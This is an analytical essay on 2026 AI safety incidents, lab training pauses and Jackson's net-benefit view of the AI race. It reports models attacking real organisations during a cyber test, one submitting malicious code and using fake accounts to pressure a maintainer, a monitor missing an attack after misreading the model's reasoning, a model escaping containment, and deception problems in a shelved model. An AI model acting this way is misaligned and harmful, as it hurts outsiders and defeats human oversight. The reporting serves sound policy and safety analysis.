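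The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its test models internet access and turned off some safeguards to find out what they could do. It ran the exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5, which would leave one among the other 79.

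In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. Its staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but it had begun on 25 July, according to a passage from the technical report quoted by Willison.

The institute accepted part of the blame. According to Cyber Daily, it had set up the exercise wrongly, leaving the models no apparent way to solve it, which pushed them towards more extreme methods. It also hadn't told them not to manipulate people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

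Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation for the institute. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The faulty exercise therefore explains why the model looked for another way to succeed, but not why it chose one that it could recognise as harmful.

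### What the tests suggest about military use

Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and commercial safeguards are running. That is less reassuring for a military, which would connect a model used for cyber operations to real networks, turn off the safeguards against hacking and tell it to attack. In those respects, the tests were closer to military use than to office work. A model that mistakes a company for its target because the names match could attack a neutral country during a crisis.

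Defenders of military use can reply that clearer orders would prevent many of these mistakes. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents listed the permitted targets, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. Newer models also did better in simulations based on the incidents. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, while Mythos 5 did so about 80 per cent of the time in one simulation.

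A rate of 30 per cent would still be far too high for a weapon. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the tests are a weak guide to what they would do on a real network. Supervision by another AI system also has limits. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning missed the incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block a model as it works, reliably caught the same behaviour.

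### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI has given the most detail about how the response set back its work. In August it announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, the first time it had paused development for safety reasons, according to Fortune. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

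Monitoring also uses computing power, about 20 per cent as much as the work being monitored, so a laboratory with a fixed budget can do about a sixth less of that work.

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed, which makes this incident closer to a loss of control than the earlier ones. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run of this type.

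OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had problems with deception and with keeping to authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for a new model. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

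The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, just over a quarter of the best open-weight model's 93-day lag behind the closed models in early December. The largest training run was delayed by more than 25 days, and work that continued during the pauses was delayed by less.

OpenAI's pause delayed the United States less than it delayed OpenAI, because Anthropic and Google could continue. If the country relied on a single national project, as some strategists want, an incident that stopped the project would stop the country's main effort.

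### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

The strategic cost may be larger for unreleased models. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

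This is what employees reportedly think, and outsiders cannot test the models. If the employees are right, the United States has a lead it cannot fully use. Customers cannot buy the models, and Hegseth's 30-day target would not get the models to soldiers without a public release.

Staff have also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. A model used this way could still speed up AI research, where believers in a decisive advantage expect the largest gains. But Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The model would help build its successors, and researchers who could not control it would have little reason to trust the results.

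### How each side uses the incidents

Critics of racing say that a country gains nothing from a system it cannot rely on. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that if Trump is right that "whoever wins AI, wins", winning must mean building systems that stay under control. She compares an uncontrolled model to a racing car without working brakes. GPT-6.1 Astra fits the comparison because OpenAI built it but had no product to sell.

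The claim is too strong for some uses. A state that doesn't care whom it hurts might accept a cyber weapon that sometimes hits the wrong company. A model that is reckless on the open internet can still be valuable for finding flaws in a country's own software, if its operators can keep it isolated. Unreliability reduces the value of a lead most in uses where a mistake could start a war or kill the wrong people.

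Defenders of speed can point to the same events as proof that safety takes time. In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground. The August pause was also partly a precaution, because OpenAI had evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI's own policy committed it to pausing. A careful company with no accidents could therefore have faced a similar delay.

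But the pauses do not show how much time safety work would have taken if OpenAI had done it earlier. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to halt many kinds of work at once, then decide one by one which could safely resume. It would have needed stronger isolation eventually, and could probably have added it with less disruption before its models escaped. So OpenAI lost some of the 25 days because it had rushed earlier, though nobody can say how many.

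OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, accepts that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems, but OpenAI also does not conclude that it should stop pausing. The paper proposes limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. A common rule would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing, as it does in Gan's model, although the White House Accord set no such limits.

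How far safety delays set the United States back also depends on what Chinese developers do, and Thorbecke reports that they have begun to spend more time on safety. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of extreme risks, and DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. The change is recent, and only 3.6 per cent of the 857 model releases, apparently Chinese, in an analysis she cites that runs to mid-September came with a safety report. Publishing a report delays a developer much less than stopping a training run, so this is only weak evidence that the two sides face similar delays.

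### Competing on net benefit

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) offers a way to count delays and accidents together. He argues that nations compete on AI's benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption, such as unrest over lost jobs.

His pentathlon has five contests: developing AGI, adopting AI in the economy, dominating the world market, using AI for military power and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety. Borrowing an image from Jeffrey Ding, he describes the competition as a sprint to advanced AI followed by a marathon of using it. The winner of the sprint gains the benefits gradually, year by year, and also bears the consequences of whatever goes wrong.

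Jackson expects many failures even where people take precautions. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures are inevitable in systems with many closely connected parts. Small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and there is too little time to correct them. AI agents act quickly and will often work inside systems already prone to such failures. In a Deloitte survey of companies using AI, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

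Jackson finds that neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's main AI policies treat the general ability to manage such accidents as a source of national advantage. He thinks this is a mistake, because a country that limits the damage and recovers quickly could overtake one that got advanced AI first.

For example, a leader might gain 100 a year from AI starting in year 1 but lose 40 a year to incidents, for a net gain of 60 a year. A follower that gets the same technology in year 3 might also gain 100 a year but lose only 10, for a net gain of 90 a year.

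| End of year | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 120 | 0 |
| 3 | 180 | 90 |
| 4 | 240 | 180 |
| 5 | 300 | 270 |
| 6 | 360 | 360 |
| 7 | 420 | 450 |

The totals are equal at 360 after year 6, and the follower leads from year 7. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how much a country loses to incidents in a year.

In Jackson's own illustration, the follower's advantage is much smaller, with costs just 5 per cent lower than the leader's. Slightly better risk management of this kind is decisive only where incidents use up most of what AI brings in. If incidents cost the leader 90 a year, they cost the follower 85.5, so the net gains are 10 and 14.5, and a follower that starts two years late catches up during year 7. If incidents cost the leader 40, they cost the follower 38, and catching up takes 62 years.

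The known harm from the 2026 incidents was far below that level. Jackson, writing in July, thought that most incidents so far had done fairly little harm, and mainly to the people and organisations that caused them. The incidents that came to light that summer were less contained, because the models had entered outsiders' systems. They matter mainly as a warning about future harm.

Supporters of speed could accept most of this. Jackson is more concerned with how people deploy AI than with how developers build it, and his remedies are mainly ways to contain damage and recover from it. A country could develop AI as fast as possible and still invest heavily in those defences. His argument is a stronger reason to be careful about putting AI into power grids and banks than to slow down a training run.

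### When the follower does not catch up

The argument fails if the leader can use its early years to shut the follower out. In the example, the leader is ahead until year 6, which would be ample time for a state with a decisive advantage to disarm or coerce its rival. Even without doing either, it could win by denying the follower chips and markets. If that cut the follower's yearly benefit from 100 to 50, the follower's net gain would be 40 a year and it would never catch up. Jackson doubts the winner could keep the benefits to itself for long, because others would have strong reasons to seek access, but he does not rule it out.

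The leader might also learn from its accidents. Jackson's illustration keeps losses constant for simplicity, but if the leader cut its losses from 40 to 10 from year 4 onwards, it would stay 90 ahead permanently. Defenders of speed count on something like this when they say that problems can be fixed later. This requires that the fix come soon and that the country can recover from the early accidents. The follower can also learn from those accidents, while the leader bears the losses.

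The follower's own caution doesn't protect it from incident losses that spread to everyone. Suppose half the leader's yearly loss of 40 also hits the follower, starting in year 1. The follower loses 20 in each of the first two years, before it has any benefits, and then gains 70 a year instead of 90. It catches up with the leader after year 18 instead of year 6. If the full 40 hits the follower, its net gain is 50 a year and it never catches up.

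Because countries share software, some of the harm from a flaw or an escaped model is likely to spread across borders. A country that is behind in AI can still invest in its own defences, but it also has a direct interest in how carefully the leader works. That gives it a reason to want common rules even if it expects to lose the race.
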